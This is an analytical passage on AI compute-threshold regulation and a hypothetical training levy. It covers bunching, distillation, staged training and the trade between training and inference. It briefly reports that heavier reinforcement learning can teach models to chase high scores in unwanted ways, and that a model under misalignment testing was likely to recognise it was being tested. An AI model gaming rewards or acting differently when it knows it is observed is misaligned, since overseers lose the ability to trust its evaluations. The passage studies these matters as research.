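If developers were avoiding the current thresholds, unusually many models should fall just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations and unusually few just above. Public data are too limited to show whether this is happening. Many leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so researchers estimate it from hardware, cost or performance. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, so an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵ does not show whether a model is above the EU threshold. The Gas Guzzler studies, by comparison, had official ratings to a tenth of a mile per gallon.

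Developers of open-weight models often publish enough information to estimate training compute. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) on each token of data, so compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. The estimates for some prominent releases from 2024 and 2025 are as follows.

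| Model | Developer | Approximate training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The nearest model below the EU threshold is 22% short of it, which is not very close for a company that can choose its training compute in advance. The Chinese developers had another reason to keep their models small, since export controls limited their supply of chips. Meta released one model below the threshold and a much larger one above it within a few months.

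Even complete data would provide only a weak test for avoidance. Suppose developers released 30 notable models a year, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The range from 8 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ covers about a tenth of an order of magnitude, so it would contain an average of about 1.5 models by chance. If avoidance doubled that to three, the increase couldn't be reliably detected, because chance alone would produce three or more about 19% of the time. Reasonable evidence would require five models in that range.

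Growth in training compute adds to the difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has estimated that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it rises from 8 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ in about two months. Epoch puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, which was above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold before that threshold existed. By mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵, and it estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed 10²⁶ early that year. The thresholds evidently did not stop the biggest developers, so any bunching would have to be among smaller companies.

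Training compute can also fall for reasons unrelated to the law. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and attributed this to the better returns it was getting from the later stages of training. A researcher looking for avoidance could easily have mistaken this drop for an attempt to stay under a threshold.

No leading developer appears to have said publicly that it kept a training run below a legal threshold. In November 2023 the start-up Inflection did report training its Inflection-2 model with about 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as the EU's threshold. The match is almost certainly a coincidence, because Inflection had already finished training when EU negotiators agreed on the Act shortly afterwards.

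### A first filter and a tax base

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because smaller models often outperform older and larger ones, and developers can improve a model after its main training run with better data, tools or more computing time per answer. She concluded that a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. If governments use compute at all, Hooker recommended that they adjust the threshold as the models on the market change and combine it with other measures of risk.

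DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence for this view. Its developer reports that it matched the leading closed models of its day with little more than a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. SB 1047's main test combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with one of $100 million in training cost, and Newsom argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. The legislature partly conceded the point in SB 53's findings, where it accepted that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

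In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds, but only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and capable models can do more harm. Compute is also easy to quantify, outsiders can check it to some extent, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. No other measure has all these advantages. Heim and Koessler would use evaluations of a model to decide which precautions it needs.

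Hooker's examples show that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but Heim and Koessler want to use it only as a first filter, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The EU rules allow the filter's mistakes to be corrected, since a developer can contest the label if a harmless model crosses the threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that stays below it. A tax has no such second stage, because it falls due as soon as the total passes the threshold. Hooker's objections are therefore stronger against a compute levy than against the laws she was criticizing.

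Heim and Koessler list being able to calculate compute before training as an advantage, and it would also help developers avoid a levy. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens, so unlike a carmaker planning a new engine, it can know the measured figure in advance and aim for 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the start. California is trying to make its threshold even more predictable. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, favouring tests that developers can apply before training and that others can verify. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust who was covered, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Changes now require legislation, so developers should have plenty of warning.

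*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies instead of individual models and selecting them by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development. A company can easily make one model slightly smaller, but cutting its whole research budget would slow everything it does. New York moved partly in this direction by replacing its compute-based test for a large developer with one based on revenue, though it kept the 10²⁶ threshold for the models themselves. A spending threshold would still be a notch if a levy depended on it, and companies near it would have a reason to record research spending as something else.

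## Would a training levy lead to smaller runs and distilled models?

Crossing a compute threshold now costs a developer that complies with the law a few million dollars at most, which is too little to change the size of a frontier model. A tax could cost far more. If a government charged a flat $500 million on every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer planning such a run could pay the levy or train a smaller model, perhaps by distilling a larger one.

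### A $500 million levy at 10²⁶ FLOP

The varnish formula also works for training runs, with distance from the threshold measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) instead of grams. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is one order of magnitude above the threshold, and a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about half an order of magnitude above it. This scale suits AI because doubling compute improves small and large models by similar amounts.

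If k is $4 billion, a developer that trains at a tenth of its preferred size loses k × 1²/2, or $2 billion, net of its savings on computing. The bunching window is then √(2 × 0.5/4) = 0.5 orders of magnitude, so it extends from 10²⁶ to about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Planned run (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above the threshold | Cost of shrinking to 10²⁶ | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.18 | $62 million | shrink |
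| 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.30 | $181 million | shrink |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.48 | $455 million | shrink |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.70 | $977 million | pay |
| 10²⁷ | 1.00 | $2 billion | pay |

The developer planning 10²⁷ FLOP would pay any levy below $2 billion. As with the varnishes, the levy leaves the largest products alone.

The $4 billion value for k is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If k were $1 billion, the window would span a factor of ten. If it were $16 billion, the window would end at about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

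The levy in this example is also large compared with the cost of computing. At DeepSeek's rental price, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $150 million. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites an older estimate of $70 million to $100 million by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A levy of $20 million would affect runs up to about 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a window of only 0.1 orders of magnitude.

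A developer's loss from shrinking its training run also depends on what its rivals do. If every leading company stopped at 10²⁶, none would lose many customers to a better model. But companies planning runs of 10²⁷ would pay the levy and go ahead, so a company that shrank its run from 3 × 10²⁶ would fall further behind them. Shrinking may therefore cost more than the formula implies.

Any delay might also be short. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a developer's preferred run size would pass through the whole window in less than nine months.

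### Where current models stand

The largest runs are probably above the window. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed about 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos.

A disclosure by Anthropic suggests that many strong models are below the threshold. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). This figure includes the later stages of training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that, since McCandlish said only "most",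 the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶.

Nesov previously guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but now thinks several of them probably took less than 10²⁶. So an informed outsider's estimate may have been off by about the width of the bunching window.

There is earlier evidence that a smaller run can produce a leading model. Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both came out in February 2025 and were among the leading models of their time. Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes.

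Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, now expects that a company could stay at the frontier without a single run above 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Better training methods would make up for the missing compute. If Kaplan is right, k is well below $4 billion for the companies with the best methods, and a levy at 10²⁶ would raise little from them. It would fall mostly on less efficient developers, whose models are not necessarily more dangerous.

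Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. A levy at that threshold could produce less avoidance at the frontier. With k still at $4 billion, a company planning a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would lose about $1.6 billion by shrinking it to 10²⁵, so it would pay the $500 million levy. The bunching would instead come from companies planning runs between 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

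A developer that shrinks its training run can recover some of the lost capability by using the remaining compute differently. Most training compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in text, but reinforcement learning afterwards can add more capability per operation. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which is probably the same model with additional reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining, though some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answers.

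A developer limited to 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have reason to train a smaller base model and follow it with more reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses the drawbacks of limits based on pretraining results, and one that worries Anthropic is this shift toward reinforcement learning. Heavier reinforcement learning amplifies mistakes in the reward, which can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways.

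Kaplan cites automated tests of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behavior. The smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, 机器之心 reports. This is weak evidence, because the largest model was the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. But if the pattern holds, a levy meant to reduce harm could push developers towards smaller models that behave slightly worse.

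### Ten small runs and one large one

A company might respond to the levy by training several models below the threshold instead of one above it. It could not combine them into a large model as easily as the Jerusalem families who bought two small flats could knock down the wall between them.

Researchers describe the benefit of a larger run with a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use a version of a law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

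L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, a run ten times larger can have √10, or 3.16, times as many parameters (N) and tokens (D). The loss term A/Nᵅ then falls by 32%, and B/Dᵝ by 28%. Ten separate runs of the original size produce ten models that each have the original loss, because no model learns from the others. The exact percentages are uncertain at this scale, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the scaling law to much smaller runs.

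Ten models may still do better together than one of them alone. Harned describes a mixture of agents, a system in which language models read one another's answers before producing a final one. Six openly available models combined this way beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of which answers people would prefer. That result is from 2024, and a test of preferred answers gives little evidence about hard problems that none of the six could solve alone. The system also has to run several models for each question, which moves some of the cost from training to inference.

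Model merging, which Harned also mentions, combines parts of different models into one. It usually works best when the models started from the same base. If a levy counted the base model's training towards each model built from it, merging would do little to keep a large project below the threshold. No leading developer appears to have said that it built its best model by either method.

When a developer trains in stages, each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced, so ten stages of 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve much the same as a single run of 10²⁷. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably already train this way, by continuing to pretrain the same base model between releases.

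A levy that treated every stage as a new run would not apply to such a model. The laws in California and New York avoid this by adding later training to the original run. However, a cumulative count could give companies a reason to start over. Suppose a company has used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a base model and wants to add 4 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would trigger the levy, but a new model trained from scratch could use almost 10²⁶ FLOP without triggering it. The company might discard a good base model and repeat most of the work, which would increase its total computing.

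### How a student learns from a teacher

A company can also use a large model to train a smaller one. In ordinary pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely.

In distillation, the teacher model computes its own next-word probabilities for the same passage, and the program adjusts the student model to match them. Suppose the passage is "She poured the tea into a" and the next word is "cup". Ordinary training treats every other word as equally wrong. A teacher might give 60% to "cup", 25% to "mug" and almost nothing to "bicycle", so the student learns more from the same sentence.

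Training on synthetic data is a looser form of distillation. The teacher model generates text, such as worked answers to mathematics problems, and the student model trains on it as it would on any other text. The student's developer needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can belong to another company.

Busbridge and colleagues tested distillation with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that a small teacher is as useful as a larger one with the same loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, but if it is too far ahead, its predictions are hard for the student to imitate and the student ends up worse. The law they fitted usually predicted a student's loss to within 1%. But their experiments were more than two thousand times smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they are better evidence about the general pattern than about a frontier student's exact score.

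In a larger example, Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick and Scout from a much bigger model, Behemoth, and trained Maverick alongside it. Compute in the table below is calculated with the 6 × parameters × tokens rule from figures Meta published in April 2025, when Behemoth was still in training.

| Model | Role | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | teacher | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 73.7% |
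| Maverick | student | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 69.8% |
| Scout | student | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 57.2% |

Maverick came within 4 percentage points of its teacher, Behemoth, with about 4% of the compute. Scout did much worse than Maverick despite using more training compute, probably in part because it has about a quarter as many total parameters. These scores don't show how much distillation helped, because Meta did not publish results for the same models trained without it. Behemoth's training compute is about five times the EU threshold, and both students are well below the threshold.

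Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reported that phi-4 scored 56% on GPQA, compared with 51% for GPT-4o, but only 3% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where GPT-4o scored 39%. A small model trained on a larger model's output can match the larger model's reasoning in some subjects without having room to store most of its facts.

According to Epoch AI, generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining it, an unusually high ratio. If a levy counted this compute, a developer with the same ratio would have to keep pretraining below 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to stay under a 10²⁶ threshold. This would matter only for models already close to the threshold.

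Developers already use distillation without a levy. DistilBERT, a language model from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. It was far smaller than current models, though, and could only do much simpler tasks.

### Whether the teacher's compute counts

The compute behind a distilled model has three parts. Using the rough rule that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token and reading takes 2, the total is

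6 × (student parameters × student tokens) + 2 × (teacher parameters × student tokens) + 6 × (teacher parameters × teacher tokens).

The middle part is the compute the teacher uses to read the student's training text and produce probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues consider four ways of counting the teacher's compute, depending on whether the teacher already exists and whether the developer can reuse its output. A tax authority could use any of the same four.

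Suppose a teacher model with 1 trillion parameters trains on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its student model has 200 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens.

| What the levy counts for the student | Counted compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | no |
| Plus the teacher's output | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | no |
| Student's training plus the teacher's training | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | yes |
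| All three parts | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | yes |

If the levy counted all the compute used, distilling a single student would be a poor way to stay below the threshold. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always produces a better model than distillation when the compute budget includes the teacher's training. Distillation saves compute only if a teacher already exists or has other uses, and even then only up to a point that depends on the student's size.

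The levy's effect also depends on whether it is due when a company trains a model or when it releases one. Take a company that trains the teacher above, keeps it private, and sells three students that each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. With a levy of $500 million per model, it would owe the following.

| Levy falls on | Teacher's training not counted for students | Teacher's training counted for each student |
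|---|---|---|
| Training | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Release | nothing | $1.5 billion |

If a levy on training ignored the teacher when assessing students, the company would have no tax reason to distil, because it would owe $500 million for the teacher either way. Once it had paid, it could make as many students as it liked. But if the levy counted the teacher's training again for every student, the company would pay four times for essentially the same compute if it made three students. It would then have a reason to sell one large model even where three small ones would be cheaper to run.

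Companies would have the strongest incentive to distil under a levy on release that didn't count the teacher. The company would save $500 million by keeping the teacher private and selling only students. Harned describes a similar possibility under the EU's AI Act, which covers models that companies put on the market or into service in the EU. A company could keep a teacher above 10²⁵ FLOP out of the EU and sell a student below the threshold there. This might not work, because the EU can also classify a model by its capabilities.

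Companies already keep their best models private for some time. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was unreleased and scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model. A levy on release would give companies another reason to do this. The levy might protect the public from misuse of the largest models, but it would not reduce the risk of accidents or theft inside the company.

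Counting the teacher's training compute is harder when another company owns the teacher. Most leading developers keep their training compute secret, so a company that buys answers from a model may not know how much compute was used to train it. A levy on training also wouldn't apply to teachers trained before it began. Since distillation is most worthwhile when a teacher already exists, companies would have the most reason to distil in the levy's first years, when those earlier teachers were still close to the frontier.

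### Separating the levy's effect from ordinary cost-cutting

Developers already distil large models into smaller ones because the smaller ones are faster and cheaper to run. Busbridge and colleagues note that answering users' requests typically costs much more over a model's life than pretraining. So if the number of distilled models rose after a levy began, much of the increase might have happened without it.

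Simply comparing training compute before and after a levy would be a poor guide to the levy's effect, because compute can fall well below its trend without one, as it did with GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pretraining would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to follow the pattern of earlier GPT models.

The best evidence that a levy had led to smaller runs would be a cluster of runs just below 10²⁶ FLOP and a gap between 10²⁶ and 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A levy should produce both, but cost-cutting should not leave the gap, because lower running costs are attractive at every size. If the government later moved the threshold, the gap should move too, as the clusters of Japanese cars did when the weight steps changed.

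Epoch AI's data could help estimate how training compute would be distributed without the levy. Epoch compared the compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 with that of the largest run, and forecast how many future models would use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. Its median forecast is 11 such models in 2030, with the number growing by 11% a year, which implies about seven in 2026. If the largest run takes 10²⁷ FLOP and the seven are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 3.5 should fall inside the window. The chance of finding none there in a given year would be about 3%, so finding none for two years in a row would be strong evidence of a response to the levy.

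The ratio of training tokens to parameters is another clue to whether a company shrank a model to avoid the levy or to reduce running costs. Running costs depend mainly on the number of parameters, while the levy depends on parameters multiplied by tokens. Suppose a company plans a model with 500 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To make the model cheaper to run, the company could halve the parameters and double the tokens, which would leave training compute unchanged. To avoid the levy, it would have to cut the product of the two by a third. If models just below the threshold had unusually few tokens for their size, the levy would be a more likely cause than running costs.

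Researchers could also compare taxed developers with untaxed ones in other countries, although Chinese companies would make a poor comparison while export controls limit their access to chips. If the levy applied when a model was released, researchers could check whether companies began withholding teacher models they would previously have sold.

All these tests need accurate figures for training compute. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores, but these estimates may be too high for distilled models. A well-distilled model scores like one that took far more compute to train, so this method could place it above the threshold when it is just below. The tax authority would have better data from developers' returns, provided that it audited them.

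## Would a training levy move compute from training to inference?

A developer that stays below a levy's threshold can also make up for lost ability after training by using more compute on each answer. A levy on training would not tax that compute, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that existing thresholds don't count it either. Transformer reports that companies already divide their compute between pretraining, later training and inference, so a levy would give them a reason to shift more of it to inference.

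### Longer reasoning, more attempts and checking

At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ × 5,000 = 10¹⁵ FLOP on a question and answer totaling 5,000 tokens.

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have the model reason for longer. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it break a problem into parts and notice mistakes. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord found that 100 times as much inference compute often raises a reasoning model's score from about 20% to about 80% on a difficult test, such as the mathematics competition AIME.

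A model can also attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one right answer in 50 attempts. Someone still has to pick out a right answer from the 50, which is easy when the answer is a computer program that must pass a set of tests and hard when it is medical advice.

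Checking also helps within a single long attempt, because the model can run its code, see it fail and try something else. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 leading models with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test. On the five main tests, they also let the models submit up to 999 answers. Scores in mathematics, computer tasks and hacking kept rising well beyond the usual token limits. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model levelled off within the usual limit, according to *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of this work.

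Models can finish some tasks only with a large token budget. AISI runs a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### Ord's two arguments

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025) gives two reasons why inference could weaken rules based on training compute. One is that a developer can train a small model and make up the difference with more inference compute after release. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. Nobody could afford that on every question, but a user might pay for it on a few important ones.

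Ord also notes limits to this argument. Extra inference often stops helping at some point, and getting past that point takes a lot of research. Models with more training benefit from inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still use a lot of both.

The other argument is that inference compute can produce training data. A developer gives a model enough inference compute to solve problems it would normally get wrong, then trains a new model of similar size to produce those better answers directly. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification.

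DeepMind used it for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. A neural network suggested moves, and a search that ran the network thousands of times found better ones. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the results of the search, then ran the search again with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network could play at a professional level on its own and, with the search, far better than any human.

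It is less clear that this works for language models, because many written answers have no test as definite as who won a game of Go. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no company use the method successfully on a language model, and thought the gains might soon run out.

But the cost of producing the data is falling fast. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests falls about 73-fold a year. Other ways of averaging the same figures give anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, so only the direction is certain.

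A levy on training wouldn't cover the compute a model uses to answer customers, and it would cover the compute used to produce training data only if the law counts it as training compute, as EU law does.

### What a tenfold cut in training costs

Ruiloba Portilla tried to measure how much inference it takes to replace training. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla combined public test results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, grouped the results by training compute and by tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

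Extra tokens brought diminishing returns on all four tests and in every half-year period. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300.

Ruiloba Portilla puts this gap at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. But 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within the range of earlier estimates. The first three rows below come from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson's 2023 study of several techniques, as tabulated in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. The fourth is Ord's rule of thumb, which draws partly on their work.

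| Basis of the estimate | Inference needed to replace a tenfold cut in training | Largest cut it can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in games | 10 times | 40-fold |
| Repeated attempts, costly to check | 28 times | 10-fold |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 100 times | 1,000-fold |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 32 times | not given |
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | 25 times | not given |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | 14 times | not given |

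When answers are easy to check, repeated attempts require more extra inference compute for each unit of training compute saved than any other technique in the table, but they could replace far more training compute in total. Ruiloba Portilla's data don't include repeated attempts.

Counting tokens probably overstates the extra inference compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If a developer cuts training compute tenfold by reducing parameters and data equally, the model has about a third as many parameters, so fourteen times as many tokens take only about 4.5 times as much compute. The saving per token can be smaller, though. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters.

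The training figures for most closed models are also estimates. Some of the best small models were trained on the outputs of larger ones, so a developer without access to a large model might need more inference than these data imply.

The amount of inference compute needed to make up for less training also varies greatly by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from extra tokens as gpt-oss-20b did. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model's advantage in using extra tokens was greater on harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training best on hard tasks, but this comparison suggests the opposite, since the smaller model gained least from extra tokens on those tasks. The comparison covers only one pair of models, each at a few settings.

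*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison, covering 19 open models. Models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters often matched ones with over 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and still used less compute per question. On easier mathematics tests, the gains from longer reasoning levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question. They continued for longer on harder tests, but extra reasoning could not solve problems that were beyond the model's ability. Nearly all the models used more compute on their wrong answers than on their right ones, so a developer relying on inference would use a lot of compute on questions its model gets wrong.

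AISI's newer results suggest that the limit is further away than most public tests show. About 8% of the tasks in its hacking tests needed at least 10 million tokens, and newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. AISI did not sort the models by training compute, so its results don't provide a new exchange rate between training and inference. They make it more likely, though, that the two work best together.

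A developer that planned to rely on repeated attempts would also train a smaller model on more data. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared models with the same training and inference budgets. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on far more data for its size, could make 27 attempts with the compute that a model with 455 million used for two. On a word-prediction test, the small model got at least one right answer 49.9% of the time, and the larger one 27.3%.

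All these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the scoring assumes that someone can always pick out the right answer. If the pattern holds for large models, avoidance would be harder to detect, because a model that a company shrank to avoid a levy might be trained on many tokens for its size, just like one it shrank to save on running costs.

### When the saving runs out

A company pays for training once but pays for inference with every query. Suppose it trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, saving 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A query to the larger model would take 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the smaller model needs 14 to 25 times as much to answer equally well, which adds 1.3 × 10¹⁶ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per query. The extra inference compute cancels the training saving after roughly four to seven billion queries.

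A chatbot with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach that point within a week, while a research tool that handles 10,000 queries a day would take more than a thousand years. If each token from the smaller model takes a third as much compute, the saving lasts for 13 to 25 billion queries, which the chatbot would still handle in less than a month.

A levy increases what the company saves by training less. At DeepSeek's rental price, 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $135 million. If the government also charges a flat $500 million on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, staying below the threshold saves the company $635 million. The table compares that company with one that had planned a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using the same cost per query for both.

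| Planned run (FLOP) | Inference per query after cutting to 10²⁵ | Queries before the saving is gone, no levy | With a $500 million levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 14 to 25 times | 4 to 7 billion | 18 to 32 billion |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 to 2.6 times | 6 to 8 billion | 210 to 280 billion |

At a billion queries a day, the company planning 10²⁶ FLOP would use up its saving in about a month, so it would pay the levy. The company planning 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take seven to nine months, so it might well cut its training, especially if it expected to replace the model within a year. The real times are probably somewhat shorter, because chips tend to run less efficiently during inference, which makes each extra query more expensive.

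A small cut in training adds little to total compute, for the same reason that small changes to the varnish cost little. Epoch AI shows that a company can minimize its total compute by balancing training against inference. If cutting training tenfold requires 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference, the total is lowest when training makes up 1.2/(1.2 + 1), or about 55%, of it. From there, cutting training by 10% raises the total by less than 1%, halving it raises the total by about 30%, and cutting it tenfold makes the total seven times as large. A company just above a levy's threshold could therefore cut its training to get below the threshold and make up the difference with inference, using very little extra compute. This would widen the bunching window.

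The extra cost of inference may also shrink over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. But queries to the larger model would become cheaper too, so the smaller model would remain more expensive to use.

### Which uses would shift

The levy would mainly move compute from training to inference in products that answer a small number of valuable questions. AISI found that an AI agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person an hour. Three million tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters take 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which costs about 90 cents at DeepSeek's rental price. Even 25 times as much compute would cost about $23, less than many skilled people charge for an hour.

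The work must also be easy to check, and the smaller model must be capable of doing it. Software, mathematical proofs and some chip design are good candidates. Mass-market chatbots, search and customer service are not, because the extra cost applies to every query and most queries are worth very little.

A company can, however, give a hard problem 1,000 times as much compute as an easy one and charge for it. Ord reported that in 2025 OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the versions that used the most inference. Under a levy, a company might sell a modest model to everyone and offer long reasoning as an expensive extra.

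Moving compute to inference would reduce some harms more than others. If a model needs 100 times as much inference for the same performance, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. That would slow harms that come from using AI on a very large scale, such as sudden job losses. It would do little against someone who needs only a few good answers, for example to make a biological weapon. Hacking is a particular concern, because an attacker can test whether an attack works and keep trying until it does.

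Inference compute could rise after a levy even if companies were not avoiding it. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that AI systems may use more compute simply because they are doing longer tasks. A better measure of avoidance would be the cost of inference relative to what a person would charge for the same work. If that ratio rose mainly for models just below the threshold, the levy would be a likely cause.

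### Where training ends

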